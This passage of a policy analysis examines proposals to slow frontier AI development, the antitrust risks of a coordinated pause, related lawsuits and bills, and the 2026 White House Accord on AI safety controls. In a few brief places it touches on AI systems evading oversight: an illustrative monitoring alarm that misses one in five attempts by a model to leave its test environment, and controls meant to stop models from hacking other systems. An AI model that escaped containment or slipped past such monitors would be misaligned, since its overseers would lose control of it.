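If Anthropic slows down, some of its customers may go to a rival that has not. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had reported early signs of recursive self-improvement at the company. This competition is the main reason Amodei wants a law that binds every frontier developer. Such a law would solve the problem among American companies, provided it also covers models that they use internally and never release.

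Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that if there were a law, the large developers would write the rules and use them to keep newcomers out. He also complains that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who could block a model. Amodei's proposals target frontier developers, so they would spare small companies at first, but a company that later reached the frontier would need evaluators and lawyers as well as computing power. Fist and colleagues share the concern about power, and would reject any regulator that seemed likely to concentrate it in a few companies or any policy that systematically put cautious developers at a disadvantage.

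The timing of the essays has made some people suspicious. Amodei wrote the first six weeks before Anthropic filed its prospectus and the second 11 days after its shares began trading. Tech Trenches reads the essays as a familiar sales pitch, in which a company stresses how dangerous, and therefore how powerful, its product is. Anthropic's shares had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before the second essay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. They rose on the day the essay appeared, but an index provider was adding the stock to its indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy, so nobody can tell how much the essay contributed.

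Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He had also supported regulation years before the company sold shares. Neither point rules out a commercial motive, but a proposal can be sound even if it helps the company that makes it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, suggests a better test of sincerity, which is for lawmakers to write the strong bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic backs it. Bullock likes much of the essay but says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported contained none of the essay's sensible proposals.

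### Those who find pacing too weak

Some critics object that Amodei would let development continue at all. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and to pause advanced development until federal rules exist. Sanders compared pacing to easing off the accelerator while driving towards a cliff.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, objects that the waiting periods are too short. He thinks they would let companies come dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement and would still let progress become much faster than it is today. In the invented example, a 90-day wait delayed the next model by only one month, which supports his objection. A wait could still be useful, because evaluators would have three months to find problems in the newest model before it helped build another. Its usefulness would depend on whether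 anyone could extend the wait when evaluators found problems.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that evaluators could find the problems in time. They argue that nobody knows how to reliably measure a model's future dangers, so a system that approves models one by one might endorse companies that are still acting dangerously. If they are right, evaluators would need more than better access and independent funding.

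Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose its benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz asks whether he would still oppose an indefinite pause if every country joined it. A worldwide pause would remove the first of these reasons, so his case would then depend on how large the benefits are and whether his confidence in safety is justified.

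### China and the talks between governments

The further behind China is, the longer American companies could slow down without losing their lead. Amodei wrote in November that the leading American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Epoch AI estimates that open models, many of them Chinese, are about four months behind, which suggests a shorter lead, but scores on hard scientific tasks suggest a longer one. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for pacing to threaten the American position, and Mowshowitz also thinks the lead is longer than Amodei does.

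Amodei would like an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, but he puts the American lead over China at six to 12 months. If American developers reached those levels a year late and Chinese developers kept to their schedule, that lead would be gone. So his plan works only if China slows down too, whether by agreement or because it cannot keep up its pace.

To make it harder for China to keep up, he supports restrictions on selling it advanced chips and the machines that make them, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model. Chinese developers that rely on copying American models would also slow down when those models improved more slowly. But chip controls take time to work, and developers can find other ways to improve. In *A plan for how the new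 Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing American model weights. If so, Chinese developers may be much closer to American developers than their published models suggest.

The same restrictions make it harder to persuade Beijing to accept an agreement. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. Wiblin thinks stricter controls would strengthen the American position in treaty negotiations. They may do so if the United States is willing to relax them in return. If China expects the controls to stay whatever it agrees to, it has little reason to slow down.

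President Trump rejected the slowdown soon after the first essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins." In polls cited by Wiblin, 67% of Americans said AI is advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. But Trump can veto a law to slow AI development, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house of Congress.

His administration has nevertheless begun to talk to China about the dangers. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. American officials called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", Reuters reported. Amodei welcomed the hotline. It could help each government learn quickly that an AI attack was an accident, but it does not require either side to slow down. An agreement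 to slow down would require both to let outsiders check what their companies were training, or to find technology that could check without revealing secrets. Fist and colleagues want the United States to start developing such technology now, before it has an agreement to verify.

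## Antitrust law and the charge of a cartel

A joint slowdown would be an agreement among competitors, and antitrust law exists largely to police such agreements. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI for allegedly making such an agreement. Amodei had anticipated the problem and suggested that the US government issue a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. This would be a kind of antitrust exemption, which lets competitors make an agreement that competition law might otherwise forbid. Most of the cooperation that safety advocates want is probably legal without an exemption, but a binding pause probably isn't.

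### The subscribers' lawsuit

The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying subscribers in the country, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They filed the case in a federal court in northern California. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, making subscriptions worth less.

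The plaintiffs date the agreement mainly to 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, but trace its origins to the employees' letter of July. They don't object if a company slows down alone, or if companies ask Congress for regulation or even for an exemption. They argue that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also warned that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between companies controlled its safety.

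The hardest part of a cartel case will probably be proving an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies, so a company acting alone cannot break it. The agreement need not be signed, and companies can make one through public statements if those statements show a conscious commitment to a common plan. But under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, a 2007 Supreme Court decision, plaintiffs must state facts in their complaint that plausibly suggest an agreement. Similar behaviour by rivals is not enough alone, because each may have acted for its own reasons.

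Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the alleged agreement as public. The statements are therefore easy to prove, but they contain few terms. No chief executive named a model, a date or a length of delay in reply to Amodei. Altman's reply helps the plaintiffs most, because he promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators and said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin. But a company can admit evaluators and still sell as much as before. In the next ten weeks, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Google released four Gemini 4 models, which does not look like a joint restriction.

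The July letter is also difficult to use as evidence of a cartel. OpenAI helped shape its wording, which ties the letter to at least one of the companies. But the signatories were asking the government to act, and the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases of the 1960s, lets competitors lobby together even for a law that would reduce competition.

The companies still have reason to be careful about what they say in public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had proposed a truce in a price war during a call with stock analysts. Anthropic made a statement of similar form in June 2026, when it said it would expect to pause if its rivals verifiably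 did so, though it was talking about safety and also wanted to involve policymakers. Only the FTC can bring this kind of case, so it doesn't help the subscribers.

When the September reports appeared, the lawsuit was only a complaint, and the companies had not commented. A judge normally has to decide whether the complaint alleges enough facts for the case to proceed before anyone weighs the evidence. The plaintiffs must also persuade the court to let them sue on behalf of all subscribers.

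### A lawsuit for a halt

Two months later, on 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative made the opposite demand, suing the same four companies and Meta to stop them from developing more advanced models (Hindustan Times, *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*). The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices, not antitrust law, and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance. According to Atkins (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*, they claim that the companies have no realistic way to prevent the catastrophes their own executives predict.

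The subscribers' lawsuit uses the chief executives' warnings as evidence that the companies colluded, and the nonprofits' lawsuit uses them as evidence that the companies know their products are dangerous. A court-ordered halt would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a judge rather than making an agreement with one another.

State governments have brought narrower cases. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and its motion was still pending in November. In October eight states sued OpenAI, seeking penalties and an order barring it from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the AI is aligned with human values. A victory in any of these cases would bind OpenAI but not its rivals. In response to Florida, OpenAI's spokesperson asked for policies that apply to the entire industry.

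### How courts judge agreements between rivals

Courts assess most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, without considering any justification. Price fixing is the best-known example. Another is an output restriction, in which competitors agree to make or sell less. If all the bakers in a town agree to bake fewer loaves, the price of bread rises even if they never discuss it.

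Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a court could put a coordinated pause in this category, because developers would be agreeing to stop making and releasing products. He quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that output limits are very likely to harm competition. That case concerned limits on televised college football, and the Court still applied the rule of reason, because a sports league cannot exist without some cooperation between its teams. The limits failed that test. AI developers would have more trouble arguing that they need to cooperate, since each can build a model without the others.

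A restriction can also survive if it is ancillary, meaning subordinate to a legitimate cooperation and reasonably necessary for it. Someone who buys a bakery may make the seller promise not to open another one across the street, because otherwise the customers would follow the seller. Similarly, two developers studying the same security flaw might agree not to release the affected feature until they had fixed it. A general pause would be hard to defend this way because the restriction would be the main purpose of the agreement.

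A plaintiff who wins an antitrust damages case receives three times their losses. Suppose 20 million subscribers each pay $20 a month, and a court finds that a joint slowdown made their subscriptions worth 5% less for a year. Each subscriber has lost $12, for a total of $240 million. The companies would owe $720 million, and any one of them could be liable for the full amount. State attorneys general can also sue, whatever the federal government decides, and the Justice Department can prosecute cartels as crimes. Felstead thinks the prospect of years in court discourages companies even from cooperation that a judge would eventually allow.

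### When competitors argue that competition is dangerous

The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethical code forbade engineers to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. Without examining whether this was true, the court called the defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and the engineers could not overrule that decision.

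AI developers could try to distinguish their case from the engineers'. The engineers' ban covered every project, safe or dangerous, whereas a pause could apply only to models that had failed a test. An engineer's client can ask about quality before signing a contract, but the victims of an AI attack on a power grid may never have dealt with the developer. Felstead thinks a court might treat a monitored pause triggered by test results more leniently for reasons like these. A company's lawyers would still need a judge to accept the kind of argument that the Supreme Court rejected when the engineers made it.

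A case about car exhaust shows why courts are suspicious of competitors who cooperate on safety. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four main American car makers and their trade association. The companies had agreed in the 1950s to research pollution controls together and share the patents without charge. According to the department, they had also agreed that none of them would install a new device before the others were ready, which removed the pressure to be first. The companies settled later that year without admitting guilt and accepted a ban on jointly delaying such devices.

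In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over AdBlue, a fluid that removes harmful gases from diesel exhaust. The companies could clean exhaust better than the law required, but they agreed on the size of their AdBlue tanks, so each could be confident that the others would not try to exceed the legal standard. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. It was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel solely for holding back technical development, with no price fixing involved.

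The car makers held back a safety technology, whereas AI developers would hold back the dangerous product. A court that looks only at the form of the agreement might overlook this difference, because both groups of competitors agree to delay releasing something better. The cases also suggest how to write a lawful safety standard. The Commission told the car makers that they had been free to agree on quality standards for AdBlue and a common design for the tank's filler neck. By analogy, AI developers should be able to agree on a minimum set of tests that each may exceed. An agreement to test for no longer than two weeks would be much closer to what the car makers did.

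A government's approval also does not make an agreement legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known about their scheme. The Supreme Court said that officials could not grant immunity without authorisation from Congress. This is a serious limit on government-brokered norms. If the White House convened the developers, drafted a pause and endorsed it, the companies could still face lawsuits for signing it. An informal waiver of the kind Amodei suggested would have the same weakness, because the Justice Department could promise not to sue but could not stop subscribers or state governments from suing.

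Governments can use antitrust law as a weapon in disputes with each other. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet stricter emissions standards than the first Trump administration wanted. The Justice Department investigated whether the four had colluded, then closed the case in early 2020 without taking action.

### Four kinds of safety cooperation

Developers' legal risk depends on how much an agreement limits what they can build and sell. Courts have little experience with AI safety agreements, so the last column of the table gives a judgment based on these rules and cases.

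| Arrangement | What a company gives up | Likely legal test | Needs an exemption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings | Some secrecy | Rule of reason | No, if it leaves out prices and release plans |
| Common testing standards | Little, if the standard is a minimum | Rule of reason | No, if outsiders have a say |
| Separate contracts with one auditor | Control over some release decisions | Uncertain | Only if one company's failure stops the others |
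| Agreement to pause | Freedom to develop and release models | Possibly illegal per se | Yes, unless a law requires the pause |

Sharing safety findings has the most legal support. The two federal antitrust agencies stated in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 then exempted it from antitrust law. In an earlier article, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead sees some merit in the argument that this exemption already covers some safety research, but would prefer Congress to say so explicitly. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged information about flaws and threats without a special exemption.

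Companies may nevertheless share less than the law allows. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead suggests that they may have feared scrutiny from regulators. They also had a commercial reason to leave out unreleased models, because a report about one reveals to a rival that the model exists and roughly what it can do.

Common testing standards are usually lawful and help customers compare products, but established companies may write them to keep others out. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members to vote against plastic conduit. The Supreme Court denied them immunity from antitrust liability. AI developers could similarly adopt a standard that requires every company to be able to withdraw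 a model after release, which open-weight developers cannot do. There is a real safety argument for that rule, so how it is adopted matters. A standards body that includes open-weight developers and publishes its reasons would be easier to defend than a private committee of the companies that benefit.

The antitrust risk of sharing an auditor depends on what the contracts require. Suppose Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each hire the same auditor. If Google's model fails a test and only Google must stop, each company has accepted a limit only on itself. But under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, Google's failure would also stop Anthropic and OpenAI from developing similar models. Felstead considers separate contracts more defensible than a direct agreement, but thinks they would still work like a coordinated restraint. Companies can conspire through separate contracts, as a federal court found in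 2013 when it ruled that Apple had helped five publishers raise e-book prices through a contract with each of them.

Embedded evaluators are a safer alternative because they can report their findings and leave each company to decide how to respond. If METR reported that OpenAI had slowed down, Anthropic could lawfully slow down too, provided the companies had not agreed to do so. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, quick information of this kind can sometimes sustain pacing.

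### Why a credible pause looks like a cartel

Arrangements that would reassure developers their rivals have stopped would also help an antitrust plaintiff. Felstead considers this the central legal difficulty.

| Feature of a pause | Why developers need it | What it would prove in court |
|---|---|---|
| A firm commitment | Nobody stops on the strength of vague support | That the companies made an agreement |
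| Notice of a failed test | The others must know when to stop | That they communicated about output |
| Verification | Each must see that the others have stopped | That they monitored one another |
| Consequences for cheating | A company might otherwise resume early | That they enforced the restriction |

Safety agreements and cartels also resemble each other in their incentives. Economists use the grim trigger, the threat to stop cooperating for good after one breach, to explain both. The calculation in the invented game stays the same if "test fully" is replaced with "charge a high price" and "release fast" with "undercut the rival". The inspectors who would make a safety agreement stable would also make a price cartel stable.

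A safety pause and a cartel can both have monitoring and penalties, so a judge cannot use those features to tell them apart. They differ in purpose and effects, which a court can examine under the rule of reason but not under the per se rule. Companies could reduce their legal risk by removing the commitment to pause or the penalties, but then each would have less reason to believe that the others would pause.

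### Guidance, reviews and existing exemptions

The Justice Department and the FTC could make cooperation less risky by explaining how they would judge it. Their joint guidelines on collaborations among competitors included "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to cause harm, but the agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 as outdated. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. In 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into possible new guidance, and several participants asked them to protect safety cooperation between AI developers. At the end of June, Felstead was still waiting for an answer. New guidelines would help with sharing and testing, but they would not bind courts or private plaintiffs.

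A developer could instead ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a specific plan. The department issued one in 2020 to six drug companies that wanted to share information about their factories to produce Covid-19 antibody treatments faster. Unlike those companies, which were cooperating to increase production, AI developers that wanted to pause would be asking the department to accept reduced output. A favourable letter also would not stop anyone else from suing.

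The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers stronger protection for joint research. It guarantees that courts will judge such research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss, so the subscribers in the hypothetical case would receive $240 million instead of $720 million. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests an amendment that would permit such restrictions when they respond to a specific danger, under a process that is transparent, limited in time and open to review. No such amendment had passed when he wrote in March.

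The Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies that help national defence, and a company that follows one gains a defence against antitrust claims. Officials supervise the companies' meetings and keep records, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work. The federal government used this power during the pandemic to let medical suppliers coordinate. President Trump has rejected a slowdown in AI development, but a president who wanted a pause could try to use this law. Courts would then have to decide whether slowing an industry helps national defence.

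The simplest legal solution is a statutory duty. If Congress required every developer to stop at a defined level of danger, the companies would be obeying the law instead of agreeing with one another. Such a law would also cover a company that refused to join a voluntary pause, which an exemption cannot do. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution and the least likely one in the near term. Amodei's November proposal for a compulsory speed limit takes this approach.

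### The exemption proposed in Congress

Some members of Congress tried to protect voluntary agreements. Latta (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed an exemption in the House of Representatives on 18 June. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, submitted a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill on 13 July, as Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026) shows. The amendment would let companies exchange information and assistance for two purposes:

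- dealing with defined AI security risks, including weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, model theft and loss of human control
- coordinating a delay or limit on AI development, training, testing or release to reduce those risks

Before coordinating a delay, the companies would have to tell the attorney general what the danger was and how far the restriction would go. Latta's version also requires notice to the FTC. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of their cooperation served another purpose. They could therefore face a long lawsuit before knowing whether the exemption protected them.

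The conditions in Latta's amendment are looser than those Felstead proposed. The amendment lets the attorney general or the FTC ask a court to stop an abuse, but it doesn't require the government to approve a delay in advance, and it sets no time limit. The notices would also stay secret, so subscribers might not learn that an agreement had delayed a model.

The wording also leaves the exemption's scope uncertain. The clause ruling out price fixing, market division and boycotts applies only to the first purpose, not to coordinated delays. A cloud company and an AI developer might therefore claim protection for jointly limiting a rival's access to computing power on security grounds, though they would have to prove their motives. On the other hand, the exemption covers exchanging information "for the exclusive purpose of coordinating strategies", so a plaintiff could argue that carrying out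 the delay remains illegal. However, the requirement to give notice of a "proposed coordinated delay" suggests that the drafters meant to protect the delay itself.

Banks and Schiff introduced a separate bill on 23 July, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) presents it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage and does not mention coordinated delays. Google supported the bill, as did groups ranging from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Their support is good evidence that they agree on sharing information about threats, but some of them might not support a pause.

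None of these proposals had solved the companies' problem by the autumn. The Senate had set the July amendment aside for possible later consideration. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. But in October the companies were still asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

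### The charge that safety protects the leaders

In business, a moat is anything that protects a company from competitors, so the administration was accusing the developers of using safety to defend their position. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had made a similar charge in October 2025, accusing Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over the rules meant to restrain them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy humanity a "HOAX". It also quotes China Daily, a state newspaper, which compared the proposed slowdown to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guests.

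Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who is much more worried about AI companies than Trump is, said there was "no world" in which he would give them an antitrust exemption. He thinks they would use it to collude and stifle competition. This objection doesn't depend on whether AI is dangerous. A few companies already control most of the best models and know far more about them than any official does. If they could decide together which danger justified a delay, they could also time the delay to suit themselves. A joint pause could save them billions of dollars on training while customers kept paying for the old models.

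But a pause would also cost the companies money, since they would lose sales of new models and still have to pay for much of their contracted computing power. Open-weight developers could catch up in the meantime, which would weaken the leaders' competitive advantage. The cartel accusation fits better if the leaders also helped to write costly rules that newcomers had to follow, or if they used the exemption to cut a rival off from chips or cloud computing. Congress could address the danger of cutting off rivals by extending the ban on boycotts to coordinated delays.

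Supporters of an exemption can answer Hawley by keeping the exemption narrow. Felstead does not want a general exemption for AI companies and thinks antitrust law should remain strict about concentration in the industry. Gale Slater of the think tank American Compass accepts that information sharing between rivals can harm competition, but thinks the Banks-Schiff bill limits that risk well. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI argues that legal protection would remove the companies' excuse for keeping quiet about threats.

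His point applies even without a new law, because companies can use antitrust law as an excuse to avoid cooperation they don't want. Altman is right that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption to do much of the work on the companies' agenda. The companies can already report security flaws to one another, agree on minimum tests and open their offices to evaluators. The lack of an exemption also doesn't explain why OpenAI had not presented a plan for its own evaluators by mid-October. The companies do need legal protection to promise one another to stop, and a public process with an expiry date would address more of Hawley's objection than a secret notice to the attorney general.

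## The White House Accord of September 2026 and the bills before Congress

On 29 September 2026, eleven days after the subscribers filed their lawsuit, leaders of all five American frontier developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company checks its own models, has an outsider check its work and reports the results to its board. The accord raised few antitrust problems because no company promises to build or sell less. It is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Several members of Congress want laws that would bind every large developer, and some of their bills would let the government stop a dangerous model. Supporters and critics disagree about whether the accord brings such a law closer or gives politicians a reason to put it off.

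### An agreement drafted by a signatory

The first draft came from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. At a state dinner for Xi Jinping in September, he sat next to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and they discussed concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang of Nvidia about principles that the large companies could accept before their next meeting with Trump. He sent a draft to other executives, and Huang helped win their support, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Gold (2026) first reported the story in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, citing an unnamed source. The companies signed about a week after the dinner, whereas the European code took nine months to write.

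Six executives signed with Trump: Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the meeting but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the White House commitments of 2023.

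The White House convened the meeting and endorsed the accord, but one of the companies wrote it. The accord sets no limit on speed, which is unsurprising because Zuckerberg had argued two weeks earlier that developers did not need to wait for one another.

### Four layers of control

The accord fits on one page, plus a page of signatures. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of it. Each company commits to four layers of "controls and audits":

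1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and they should keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
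4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company acts on them.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* points out that the clause about hacking followed that summer's disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and said they would keep their commitments whether or not a law required it.

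Suppose a developer has an alarm that should go off whenever a model tries to leave its test environment. The internal team tests the alarm and finds that it works. The outside auditor runs harder tests, finds that the alarm misses one attempt in five, and tells the board committee, which makes the company fix it. Reporting to the committee could correct a weakness, since OpenAI's executives had put the release schedule ahead of a warning about monitoring. A committee of outside directors would have less reason to do that, although directors also answer to shareholders.

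### What the text leaves out

The accord has several gaps that matter for competition between the companies:

- Penalties: a company that ignores the accord faces no fine and loses no contract under it.
- Publication: the auditor reports to the company's own board, and no one has to show the report to rivals, customers or the government.
- A common test: Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither sets up a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a testing method.
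- Independence: the text does not define who counts as an independent auditor.
- Speed: the companies accept no waiting period and no danger threshold at which they would stop.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, focuses on the missing definition of independence. One developer could keep the promise by hiring a rigorous auditor, and another by hiring a firm that helped design the controls it audits. A developer could also limit the audit to a few minor risks, and customers might mistake a good result for approval of the whole system. She wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their commercial ties, explain their methods and submit to quality reviews. Her company sells accredited AI audits and would gain from such rules, but financial auditors have long worked under similar ones.

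Under the accord, even a well-qualified auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company whose controls are designed to do little could pass. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had a similar problem even after it brought in outside auditors.

If companies do not publish their audits, the accord also does little to reassure their rivals. Google would learn nothing from Meta's audit unless Meta shared it. The regular meetings might help if companies use them to compare results, but the accord does not require this.

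### The first deadlines

The companies met administration officials on 3 December, nine weeks after the signing, and agreed on the accord's first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire the outside auditor |
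| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

The accord remains "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). But the deadlines make it easier to check whether a company has kept its promises. For example, it is easier to establish whether a company has an auditor on 31 December than whether its controls are "robust".

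Four weeks is little time to find a qualified auditor with no ties to the company. Anthropic has a head start because it already works with METR and Accenture. To meet the deadline, a company might choose a firm it already employs, which would raise Desai's question about independence.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump created a task force to coordinate federal AI policy, named the Super Intelligence Force after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and has no background in the technology industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

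STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) lists the force's other leaders as FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology official Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, so its report is due around 1 February 2027. It will also examine how companies report AI incidents and how the government could respond better under its existing powers.

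The force has a mandate to keep America ahead as well as to reduce risks. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that Trump told it to ensure that the country "continues to lead the World". Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and argued that leading would help the United States deal with the dangers. The race models rest on the same reasoning, applied to companies instead of countries, and it makes the force unlikely to advocate pacing. The force's main contribution to the accord so far has been the December meeting, which set dates for what had been general promises.

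### A secret review before release

The government has a separate process for examining new models. In June, Trump's Executive Order 14409 told a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the White House decided to keep the framework secret. She accepts that officials should review models with advanced hacking abilities, but objects that without published thresholds and time limits, the outcome may depend on a company's relationship with the administration.

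De Mooy suggests copying the approach used for export controls on computer hardware. The government publishes the performance level at which those controls apply, so companies know whether their hardware is covered, but keeps its own assessment methods classified. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocates asked Trump to publish the framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

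A secret review could find dangers that a company's own auditor missed. But it can do little to ease the competitive pressure, because companies cannot tell whether the government held their rivals to the same standard.

### Supporters and critics of the accord

In a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), Zuckerberg called the accord a significant step because the leaders of "every major American lab" had made the commitment. Full membership is an advantage over earlier arrangements. Meta had rejected the European code and xAI had stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum, so a careful company could point to important rivals that had accepted less. But all five developers had also signed the Seoul commitments, and several later weakened what they promised there.

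The libertarian Cato Institute supports the accord mainly for its flexibility. Its paper *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that companies can change their methods as models change, without waiting for a government to license an auditor. It also mentions a possible penalty outside the accord's text. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, which may include a company that publicly promises an outside audit and never gets one. The December deadlines would make such a case easier to prove, except for the board meeting, which the companies only aim to hold.

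No one knows whether the FTC would bring such a case. Ferguson leads the agency and helps run the Super Intelligence Force, and the FTC was already investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over how they contain their models and disclose incidents. Cato itself worries that the accord does not limit what the government may do to a company that falls short. Officials could use lawsuits or export controls with little justification, and they have already punished Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. Cato also asks what happens when a new frontier developer that never signed the accord appears.

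Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called the accord "a recipe for disaster". AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a blog post hostile to the companies, argues that the accord requires less than the companies had publicly demanded that same month, when Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for binding rules. The post overstates its case when it claims that every signatory already had all four layers. Stelling and colleagues gave most of the safety frameworks they assessed a zero for internal audits. The companies also would not have needed to agree in December to form the internal teams if each already had one that met the terms.

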